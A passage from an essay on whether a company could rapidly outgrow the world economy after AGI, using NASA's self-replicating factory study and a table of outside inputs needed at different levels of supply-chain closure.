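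These percentages are by weight, which understates the importance of the missing part. A factory's computer chips weigh almost nothing but are among the hardest things to make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* argues that true self-replication needs nearly 100% closure in materials, energy and information. NASA's factory could manage with less only because someone on Earth would keep sending supplies.

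The same problem applies to Davidson's company, this time in money. To make 400 trillion dollars of capital, it would need the following from outside:

| Closure by value | Outside inputs needed | Share of the rest of the world's output over nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 trillion dollars | 42% |
| 99% | 4 trillion dollars | 4% |
| 99.9% | 400 billion dollars | 0.4% |

At 99% closure, the company could perhaps afford the 4 trillion dollars, but it might not find anyone able to supply the goods. Because its capital doubles every month, about half of the outside inputs, worth 2 trillion dollars, have to arrive in the last month. Each supplier would also have to double its deliveries every month, but ASML makes only a few dozen of its most advanced machines a year. Once its stocks run out, the company can grow no faster than the supply of the inputs it can neither make nor replace, even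 if they are only 1% of what it needs.

NASA's design would take one year to copy itself, which is close to Davidson's first estimate of how long capital would take to double after AGI, and far too slow for the company to win in nine months. The study also cites a proposal for a factory that could make its own weight in metal products in less than six days. But that factory would only partly copy itself, and metal products are much easier to make than the robots and chips that would run it.

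A factory that could copy itself completely would free its owner from suppliers, but it would be very hard to keep from rivals, since anyone who obtained one could make more. NASA's team doubted that any government or company could hold back the spread of such machines for long. It suggested that a seller might offer a "mule", a factory lacking one element it needed to reproduce, but expected a black market in kits supplying the missing element.
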